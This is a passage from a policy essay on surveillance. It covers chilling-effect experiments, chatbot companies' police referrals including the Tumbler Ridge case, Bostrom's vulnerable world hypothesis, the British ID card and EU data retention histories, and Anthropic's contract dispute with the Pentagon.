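Experiments avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. In November 2023 Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan online. Before the political questions, some read that the government might be able to see their online activity, others that encryption protected their answers, and the rest read neither. The warning raised the share of "prefer not to answer" replies to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points, mostly because of a question about whether protest was justified. It had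 no effect on a harmless question about long working hours.

The promise of encryption made no measurable difference. People may not have believed it, or they may have given up on privacy, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Even without the warning, 29 per cent declined to answer the question about protest, so the 3.3 points are the effect of one more reminder in a country where people already have reason to be careful.

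In a Swiss experiment, Festic and colleagues tested whether reminders of data collection have an effect in a democracy. Over six weeks, 827 people received 19 prompts, each with a news article on a sensitive subject. The version of each article was chosen at random, with a 70 per cent chance that it mentioned data collection. For example, one version reported on an abortion ban in American states, and the other on women deleting period-tracking apps because of such a ban.

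Mentions of data collection lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They also cut the odds that someone felt comfortable searching for information by 13 per cent, and the odds of answering a personal question by 23 per cent. But the articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points. Comfort changed much more, which suggests that the articles may have reduced it partly by making the subject itself seem more dangerous.

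Comfort with sharing opinions also rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, more than a single reminder lowered it, even though people felt increasingly watched. They may have been getting used to monitoring, though each prompt concerned a different subject. Comfort with disclosing personal information fell over the same period.

Other studies have found little or no effect on what people say. Festic and colleagues list an analysis of more than 7 million Facebook comments after Germany passed a law against online hate speech. It found a slight rise in the share of deleted comments but no other sign of self-censorship. A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong found no direct effect of the national security law on expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, took more care over their privacy, and became more politically active. Surveys that ask people whether surveillance has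 changed their behaviour find much larger effects, with between 20 and 45 per cent reporting a change in one Swiss case, but people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

None of these experiments tested AI surveillance. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on China, offers one explanation for the mixed results of research on surveillance and protest. It argues that visible cameras make people more cautious, while facial recognition lets the authorities identify organisers before a protest grows. A study of ordinary people's caution would miss the organisers whom police had already stopped.

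Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* makes a stronger claim, that surveillance often stops protests from forming. It cites research that 11 governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance and that cameras cluster where opposition parties organise. The claim may be true, but the article does not compare cities that have the cameras with similar ones that don't.

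### Whether constant surveillance stops moral change

In July 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Penney made a broader argument in The Guardian, republished on Schneier on Security as *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*. They expect AI systems to notice every offence, however small, and fine the offender immediately. They point out that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely condemned, and that many people came to accept them before the law changed. That acceptance, they argue, depended on people who experimented despite the law and eventually showed others that morality could change. If surveillance deters such people, they write, "social progress becomes impossible".

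On this view, monitoring can do harm without any abuse of power. If an honest government perfectly enforced laws that most people supported, it would still prevent them from learning that some of those laws were mistaken. Deterring shoplifters is a benefit, but nobody can predict which of today's offences people will later regard as harmless.

Surveillance and heavy policing have not always prevented social change. The FBI investigated the NAACP for decades and bugged Martin Luther King Jr., yet Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. The civil rights movement did much of its work in public, so it is a better test of whether political organising can survive surveillance than of whether private experiment can. East Germany is a closer test of private experiment. It stopped punishing sex between adult men in 1968, and in 1988 its parliament voted to remove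 the remaining special provision on homosexuality, although the Stasi had been spying on gay and lesbian groups. In the United States, the movement to legalise marijuana grew while police were making hundreds of thousands of marijuana arrests a year, and those arrests became one of its main arguments.

Schneier and Penney anticipate comparisons with earlier surveillance, arguing that AI surveillance has no real precursors and that the FBI's and the Stasi's methods now look archaic. They are right that the older systems missed most of what happened in private. Most marijuana smokers, for example, were never caught. Surveillance may also have prevented reforms that nobody now remembers. But if the new systems have no precedent, history can't support a confident prediction about them either.

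Perfect enforcement might even speed up some reforms. If every marijuana smoker had received a fine the same evening, millions of voters would have had a reason to change the law. A small minority would not have enough votes to protect itself this way.

The effect on reform also depends on who falls silent. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which perfect surveillance leaves people no reason to dissent only slightly, so the bold defy the authorities and everyone else conforms. Karpa found that the warning about surveillance raised refusals to answer by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by only 0.9 points among others. A small average effect could therefore hide a larger one among the people most likely to question accepted views. However, people who followed foreign media were more willing than others to answer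 overall, and in Hong Kong fear was associated with more political activity.

Societies can also learn from places with different laws. Massachusetts let same-sex couples marry in 2004, eleven years before the Supreme Court required every state to do so, and other Americans could watch the results without anyone breaking the law. But Massachusetts might not have allowed these marriages without the couples who had lived together discreetly for decades.

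## Monitoring people's use of AI in the name of safety

Much of the private experimentation that Schneier and Penney want to protect now happens in conversations with chatbots, and chatbot companies can read those conversations. They do so mainly to prevent violence, fraud and other crimes, and they sometimes tell the police what they find.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first scans conversations with software. Its tools, listed in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), language models that reason about the text, and hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal images. When the software flags a conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can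 dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for closer investigation. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

Suppose a novelist asks how a character could poison a rival without leaving traces, and a classifier flags the question. A reviewer who sees forty pages of manuscript above it will dismiss the flag, but would be more concerned if the same question followed three weeks of complaints about a brother-in-law. Reviewers need this context to avoid reporting novelists, but giving it to them means that a stranger may read much of what a person has written in confidence.

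Anthropic, which makes Claude, works in a similar way. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) says a Safeguards Team monitors for violations and may warn users or suspend their access. The company may also disclose a user's data when it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. However, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic's policies do not say who decides to call the police, how quickly, or by what standard. Google warns users of its chatbot Gemini that human reviewers read some conversations, and its general policy allows it to contact the authorities if it believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm.

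Police who want to read someone's chats normally need a warrant or similar legal order. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. When a company reports a user on its own initiative, the police can learn what that person wrote before any judge has considered whether they should see it.

### What the companies count

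OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). If 500 million people used ChatGPT in that time, this would be about one referral for every 2.5 million users. The company did not give an earlier figure for comparison, say which countries received the referrals, or say how many led to charges. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including any of these details. Anthropic and Google appear to publish no count of their voluntary reports about chatbot users.

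The companies publish more about requests from governments. In the table, "content" means what users and the chatbot wrote, and "account details" means facts such as a name or email address.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
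| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Government demand for OpenAI's data roughly doubled or tripled in half a year, depending on the type of request, though from a low level. The company turns some requests down. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that in late 2025 it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the Anthropic figures come from Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

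Account bans are far more common. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, 2026), the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals are a poor measure of violence because they include every kind of violation, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Users appealed about 398,000 of the 2026 bans and won about 42,000 of those appeals, or roughly one in ten. Someone whom the company wrongly reports to the police has no comparable way to undo the report.

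American law already requires companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they find on their services. OpenAI made 126,597 child safety reports in the first half of 2026. Images of child sexual abuse are themselves illegal, so a reviewer usually has to recognise a crime that has already happened. A reviewer deciding whether an angry user will attack someone has to make a prediction from text alone.

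### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, including five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then took her own life. About two weeks later, an OpenAI vice-president gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The letter also disclosed that the killer had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

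According to the letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have reported the account under the new criteria. The company promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

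On 21 September British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case there. The plaintiffs seek to recover public costs such as policing, health care and a new school. They rely on a 1976 California decision about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill a woman, and ask the court to impose a similar duty to warn on an AI company. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

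In February, the province's independent privacy commissioner separately asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of the killer's interactions with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The company may have good legal grounds, but its challenge delays an outside check on its account of what happened.

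Public discussion of the case often treats the province's allegations as established facts. They stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account without telling police | Admitted by OpenAI |
| Reviewers recommended telling police and leaders refused | Alleged in the lawsuit, untested |
| The killer discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months | Reported by Mother Jones from the chat logs |
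| OpenAI had a legal duty to warn the police | No court has applied such a duty to an AI company |
| ChatGPT's replies influenced the killer | Alleged, and part of the commissioner's inquiry |
| A report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack | Unknown |

The account of the chat logs comes from *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which summarises the Mother Jones investigation.

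### A ratchet in progress?

OpenAI has lowered its threshold for telling the police about a user. Its policy still uses the word "imminent", just as Section 215 kept the word "relevant", but a user no longer has to mention a victim, a weapon or a date to be reported. Swedish lawmakers made a comparable change in 2015 when they replaced a test that police had found too hard to meet. OpenAI's threshold is still much stricter than Section 215's was, since it excludes nearly everyone.

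OpenAI has also added responses that do not involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also give every user, including historians of school shootings, less detail about past mass attacks.

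Chats are also becoming easier to link to names. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. Anthropic's privacy policy for consumer accounts has covered biometric identity checks since July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*.

The stated purpose has changed much less. The known police reports concern threats of violence, and there is no public evidence that an AI company has reported anyone for lawful political opinions. Canada also has not clearly made police reports compulsory. Its Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot services to intervene in a crisis, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), but that could mean directing a user to a helpline.

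The timing also doesn't quite fit a crisis-driven ratchet. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Tumbler Ridge may have sped up a change already under way. A ratchet also requires the new powers to outlast the pressure, which can't yet be tested because the pressure is still growing. On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors urged AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police.

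Lawsuits could keep pushing the threshold down even if nobody intends it. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack someone, *L* the company's loss if it stays silent and the attack happens, and *F* its loss if it reports a harmless person. If a report would prevent the attack, a company that thinks only of its own losses should report whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means whenever

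*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 times *F*, the company should report anyone with at least a 1 per cent chance of attacking. If lawsuits raise *L* to 999 times *F*, the threshold drops to 0.1 per cent, and 999 out of 1,000 users who only just meet it are harmless. The company's *F* is small because the user bears most of the harm from a mistaken report. Courts could raise *F* by making companies pay for careless reports as well as for carelessly failing to report.

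A low threshold may still be right. A visit from a well-trained officer is a small harm compared with eight deaths, and some people who write about killing would welcome help. But whether the harm stays small depends largely on what the police do after the visit.

### Arrests after company reports

Sheriff's deputies in Bonita Springs, Florida, arrested a 30-year-old woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" their office. Anthropic's software flagged her messages, a reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Brinsa adds that she wrote the next night that she had a new gun. She now faces a felony charge for making a written threat. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude as a diary.

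Writing a violent fantasy in a paper diary is not usually a threat, because nobody else reads it. Florida prosecutors may have to show why a message to a chatbot is different. But deputies who learned that a woman with a new gun had written about shooting them could hardly ignore it.

In August a Claude user in San Francisco said in messages that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the police four days later. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested or charged him. Anthropic had an interest in reporting a threat to its own staff, but most companies would have done the same.

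Prosecutors in Israel have indicted a 41-year-old man from Katzrin after a similar report, according to Zman Israel's *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026), a commentary on the case. The indictment alleges that he told Claude about his murderous thoughts towards his wife during a dispute over divorce and property.

OpenAI cites a Brazilian case as an example of a helpful referral. The FBI passed OpenAI's information to Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag. That puts his arrest in June, so the referral cannot be one of the 200 made from July to September. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over what he wrote without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could change how a court reads his words,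 for example if they encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction.

These reports may have saved lives, but we cannot tell from an arrest alone that an attack would otherwise have happened. The cases also involve people who typed their thoughts into a service that could identify them. A careful attacker can run a downloaded model on a private computer, where no company reviews the conversation.

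### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest argument for much wider monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

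Nuclear weapons might have been such a technology. They require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physicists in the 1930s did not know how difficult a bomb would be to build. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could release atomic energy by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. In that world, governments could not ban glass, metal and electricity, and cities would not survive for long.

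The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

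Several kinds of technology could make the hypothesis true, including weapons that tempt states to strike first. The argument for monitoring individuals rests on the kind that puts mass destruction within one person's reach. Its premises are:

1. Continued research will eventually make it easy for one person or a small group to kill on a vast scale.
2. Nobody can reliably prevent the discovery or keep it secret.
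3. Among billions of people, a few will want to use it even if they gain nothing and die themselves.
4. Punishment comes too late, so the authorities must stop each attempt during its preparation.
5. They cannot do this dependably without watching nearly everyone.

The last two premises require an extraordinarily high success rate. If 1,000 people try over a generation and the authorities stop 99 per cent of them, ten still succeed. To have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 1,000, the authorities could miss, on average, only one attempt in 10,000. Ordinary policing does not come close to that rate for any crime.

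Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. When the article appeared, the software was the doubtful part. Cost is a much weaker objection now that a language model can read a country's messages for less than a dollar per person each year.

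Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he says nobody should be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, he sees it as one reason for more surveillance and global government, and other reasons may outweigh it. He warns that a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if its builders never intend to use it that way. To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision.

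### When the watchers are the danger

A panopticon protects people from one another, but not from the officials who run it. Governments killed tens of millions of their own subjects in the twentieth century, far more than lone murderers did. Officials with access to every recording could find anyone who tried to remove them. The independent parties Bostrom proposes would help only while they stayed independent, and the American oversight board lost most of its members in a single month.

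The economist Bryan Caplan explains in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why a totalitarian government might last. Past totalitarian states softened or collapsed partly because less committed successors took over when the founders died, and partly because people could see that life was better elsewhere. Better surveillance makes it easier to identify dissenters and enforce loyalty among possible successors. A world government would leave no freer countries for comparison.

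Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. The estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. Caplan acknowledges that these are guesses, but the difference between them matters more than the exact numbers. Bostrom's panopticon would have to cover every country, because an attacker could otherwise prepare in one that did not join. The global authority needed to enforce it would remove much of what has made totalitarian rule temporary.

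Defenders of the panopticon can answer that people recover from tyranny more often than from extinction. That is a strong reply if an easily made weapon that can destroy civilisation is possible and surveillance would work, but both are uncertain. A century of research has not yet produced such a weapon, but this is little reassurance, because people living before its invention could always have said the same. Biology is the most plausible source of one. Even there, growing and spreading a dangerous pathogen takes skills and materials that an instruction manual does not supply, though better AI may reduce the need for skill faster than the need for materials.

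The hypothesis also justifies less of today's monitoring than it might seem to. A man with a rifle can do terrible harm, but he cannot kill a seventh of humanity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers scams and influence operations as well as biological misuse, and the company shares intelligence about such cases with the authorities where it thinks this is appropriate. Each may be worth stopping. But a system that a government accepts because of engineered plagues can easily end up being used to look for fraud, and reading everyone's conversations has to be justified separately for each purpose.

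### Controls on materials and chips

Narrower controls could avoid much of the dilemma. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium instead of watching everyone who studies physics. Many companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. These checks affect laboratories that buy DNA and don't require monitoring everyone else's conversations.

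Such screening has gaps. Not every supplier does it, an attacker can divide an order between several companies, and a laboratory with its own synthesis machine may not need a supplier. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. Software updates caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions. These gaps are good reasons to improve screening before monitoring the whole population. But if a weapon needed only glass and metal, controls on materials would fail, and Bostrom's argument would be at its strongest.

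Computing hardware is another possible checkpoint. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house them use a great deal of electricity. A regulator could monitor a limited number of buildings, either by requiring the data centres' owners to report very large training runs or by inspecting the chips to check what they had computed.

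This would do little about models that already exist. Once a company publishes a model, people can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than its training required. More efficient methods also gradually reduce the number of chips needed for training. If regulators respond by lowering the reporting threshold, the rules will cover universities and small companies, and eventually individuals. The authority that decides who may use the chips could also favour its friends, which would concentrate power without anyone reading private messages.

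### Splitting the knowledge of who is who

China's identity system for AI agents keeps users anonymous but traceable by dividing identifying information between two government bodies, an approach that *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls split-knowledge binding. The Ministry of Public Security knows a person's verified identity but not which agent belongs to them. The State Information Center can link the agent to a pseudonym but does not know whose pseudonym it is. Businesses that deal with the agent have neither the person's identity nor the link to the pseudonym.

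If an agent defrauds a shop, the shop has a signed record of which agent placed the order. To find the agent's owner, an authority with the legal power to do so must get half of the identifying information from each of two agencies. Neither agency can identify the owner alone, so an official who bribed or pressured one of them would learn nothing useful. A request to both also leaves a record at each agency.

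How much the system reveals depends partly on how often an agent has to sign. It could sign once when it connects to a service, with each request that requires accountability, or with every message. More frequent signatures make it easier to prove who did what, but let a service link more of an agent's activity over time. The Chinese design has agents sign individual requests, but lets services that do not need accountability accept unsigned ones.

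The separation is organisational. No cryptography prevents the two agencies from combining their records, and both belong to the same state. A cryptographic scheme could split the key among several holders so that a minimum number had to cooperate, but according to the paper, this has the same limit if all the holders are under one government. Holders in different countries would be harder to compel, though few states would let foreigners block a murder inquiry. People who work for bodies that run the system co-wrote the paper, and this version predates the launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it offers no evidence of how officials use their power to trace people.

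The method also does not prevent a catastrophe, since tracing starts after an agent has done harm. It may deter fraud, because a fraudster wants to stay out of prison, but Bostrom's attacker does not care about being identified. Split knowledge is therefore an alternative to making every agent's owner public, but it cannot replace controls on dangerous materials.

For ordinary crimes, splitting the register between two agencies is much better than keeping a single register that any official can search. But the split guards only against one agency acting alone. It gives no protection if a new law widens the grounds for tracing, because the law would bind both agencies. If legislators made insulting an official a reason to trace an agent, each agency would hand over its half, and the records would show that both had followed the rules.

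## Limits that held and systems that were withdrawn

A new law can override the separation in a split register, but it can also abolish a register. Britain has scrapped identity cards twice, but it destroyed the records behind them only the second time.

### Britain's identity cards

Parliament introduced the first identity cards in 1939 for conscription, rationing and wartime security. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the register. That December, police stopped a motorist named Clarence Willcock, who refused to show his card. The High Court upheld his conviction in 1951, but Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, criticised the police for routinely demanding cards under a law meant for wartime. A newly elected government ended the cards in February 1952. It kept the register, which the National Health Service used as its central index of patients.

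The second scheme was far more ambitious. The Identity Cards Act of 2006 let the government hold about fifty categories of information on each person, including fingerprints and past addresses. The Labour government wanted the scheme to fight terrorism, identity fraud and illegal working. In November 2007 the tax authority lost two discs with the personal details of 25 million people, which made a central database of everyone much harder to defend.

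The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both campaigned against Britain's identity card scheme. They formed a coalition in May 2010, introduced a repeal bill within weeks and passed it in December. Under the new act, the cards became invalid after one month, and the home secretary had to destroy everything in the register within two. A minister put the last hard drives through a shredder in February 2011.

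The scheme was easier to withdraw because it was new. Only about 15,000 British citizens had a card, so no department had built its work around the data and few officials had a reason to defend it. The coalition left other records in place. Foreign residents still needed biometric permits under a separate law, and the Passport Office kept its photographs. In 2025 the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International reported that police facial recognition searches of the passport database had risen from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023.

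In September 2025 another Labour government announced a digital identity, held on a phone, that everyone would have to use to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement to use the identity, though it still planned to make digital right-to-work checks compulsory by 2029. The 2010 repeal had not settled the question permanently, but it had left no old register to reopen, so ministers had to make the case for a new system in public.

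### Data retention in Europe

Courts can strike down a power without waiting for an election, but governments have more ways to get around a judgment than to recover destroyed records. After the bombings in Madrid and London, a 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, and to keep these records on every customer for between six months and two years.

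Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, sued in 2006, and more than 11,000 people joined a similar case in Austria. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice declared the directive invalid. The judges accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but objected that the directive covered practically the whole population and did not require a court or other independent body to approve access.

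The judgment removed the instruction to member states, but not the national laws they had passed to carry it out. The next day, Tele2, a Swedish phone company, told its regulator that it would stop keeping the records and delete those it had. The regulator ordered it to resume keeping them. That July, Britain's parliament passed a replacement law in four days.

Tele2 and a group of British challengers took these national laws to the same court and won in December 2016. The court ruled that member states could not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. The ruling led Sweden to give prosecutors control over access. It had less effect in Britain, because the emergency law was due to expire ten days later and parliament had already replaced it. The new law also let ministers order companies to record which internet services people connected to.

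The court later made exceptions. In October 2020 it allowed general retention for a limited, renewable period when a state faces a serious and genuine threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable. It also allowed companies to keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for investigating serious crime. In April 2024 it extended the IP address exception to lesser offences such as illegal downloading, provided that companies store the addresses separately from other data.

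Governments have used this leeway. Each autumn from 2021, the French prime minister issued a new one-year data retention order on national security grounds. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap that included work on new common retention rules. In December 2025 Germany's justice ministry proposed requiring internet providers to keep IP addresses for three months.

The police have a reasonable case for some retention. They can't get data about a past crime if the company didn't keep it, and an IP address may be the only lead to someone sharing images of child abuse. The court's preferred alternative, keeping data only on certain people or places, requires some idea of where crimes will occur. But after Germany's constitutional court struck down the national retention law in 2010 and ordered companies to delete the records, researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg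 found no clear fall in the share of crimes that police solved. Failures in a small number of online cases might still not show up in national crime figures.

Germany also shows that a court's limit can last. It passed a new retention law in 2015, but the regulator suspended enforcement days before companies had to comply, and German companies had no general duty to retain data for well over a decade. In France, by contrast, general retention never really stopped.

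### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam ended a monitoring system without an election or a lawsuit. The city wanted software called SlimmeCheck to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed what happened in a 2025 investigation, with access the city provided.

Engineers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that did not include nationality or gender. The first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, because other facts in a file can stand in for nationality. The engineers then gave some past cases more weight in training, and the gap almost disappeared in tests.

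In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over roughly three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. In November the alderman responsible for welfare ended the project, after the city had spent about €500,000 on it.

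The politician who stopped SlimmeCheck was also in charge of it, so the oversight was not independent. But he had promised a fair system, and the measurements made it hard to argue that he had one. A council of benefit recipients had opposed the model, and a scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud had brought down the national government in 2021. A city with less to fear from bad results might have called for another round of adjustments.

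Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. They can be biased too, and the model had been trained on their past decisions. The pilot also tested only for accuracy and equal treatment, so a system that accurately identified a government's critics and treated men and women alike could have passed.

### A supplier refuses

Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the American government used its model Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a version made for national security work. The terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not then regard these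 two limits as a security risk. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 agreed a deal worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

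In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut out suppliers that might compromise its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that the model was essential to national security.

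Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation came on 3 March. Hegseth based it on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

### Two courts and two laws

The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the designation under that law within four weeks. According to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found the government's measures were probably unlawful and noted outside groups' warnings that the measures would discourage open discussion of AI safety.

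On 27 August Lin made the block permanent. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But the company could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government no longer disputed this. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

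The second law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under it. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

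The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who can manipulate a product so that it does not perform a function, whatever their motive. Although Anthropic has no hidden switch, it shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions.

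Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or be called a threat too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the law, as the court read it, a potentially coercive tool. CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern applies to any supplier that wants to keep a limit in a defence contract.

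The appeals judges said they did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin relied heavily on what Hegseth and Trump had written in public, including Hegseth's charge of "arrogance", while the appeals court gave more weight to the contract dispute. Both explanations may be partly true, since an official can be angry about criticism and also want the clause.

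For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Lin's ruling lifts Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

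### The case for the Pentagon

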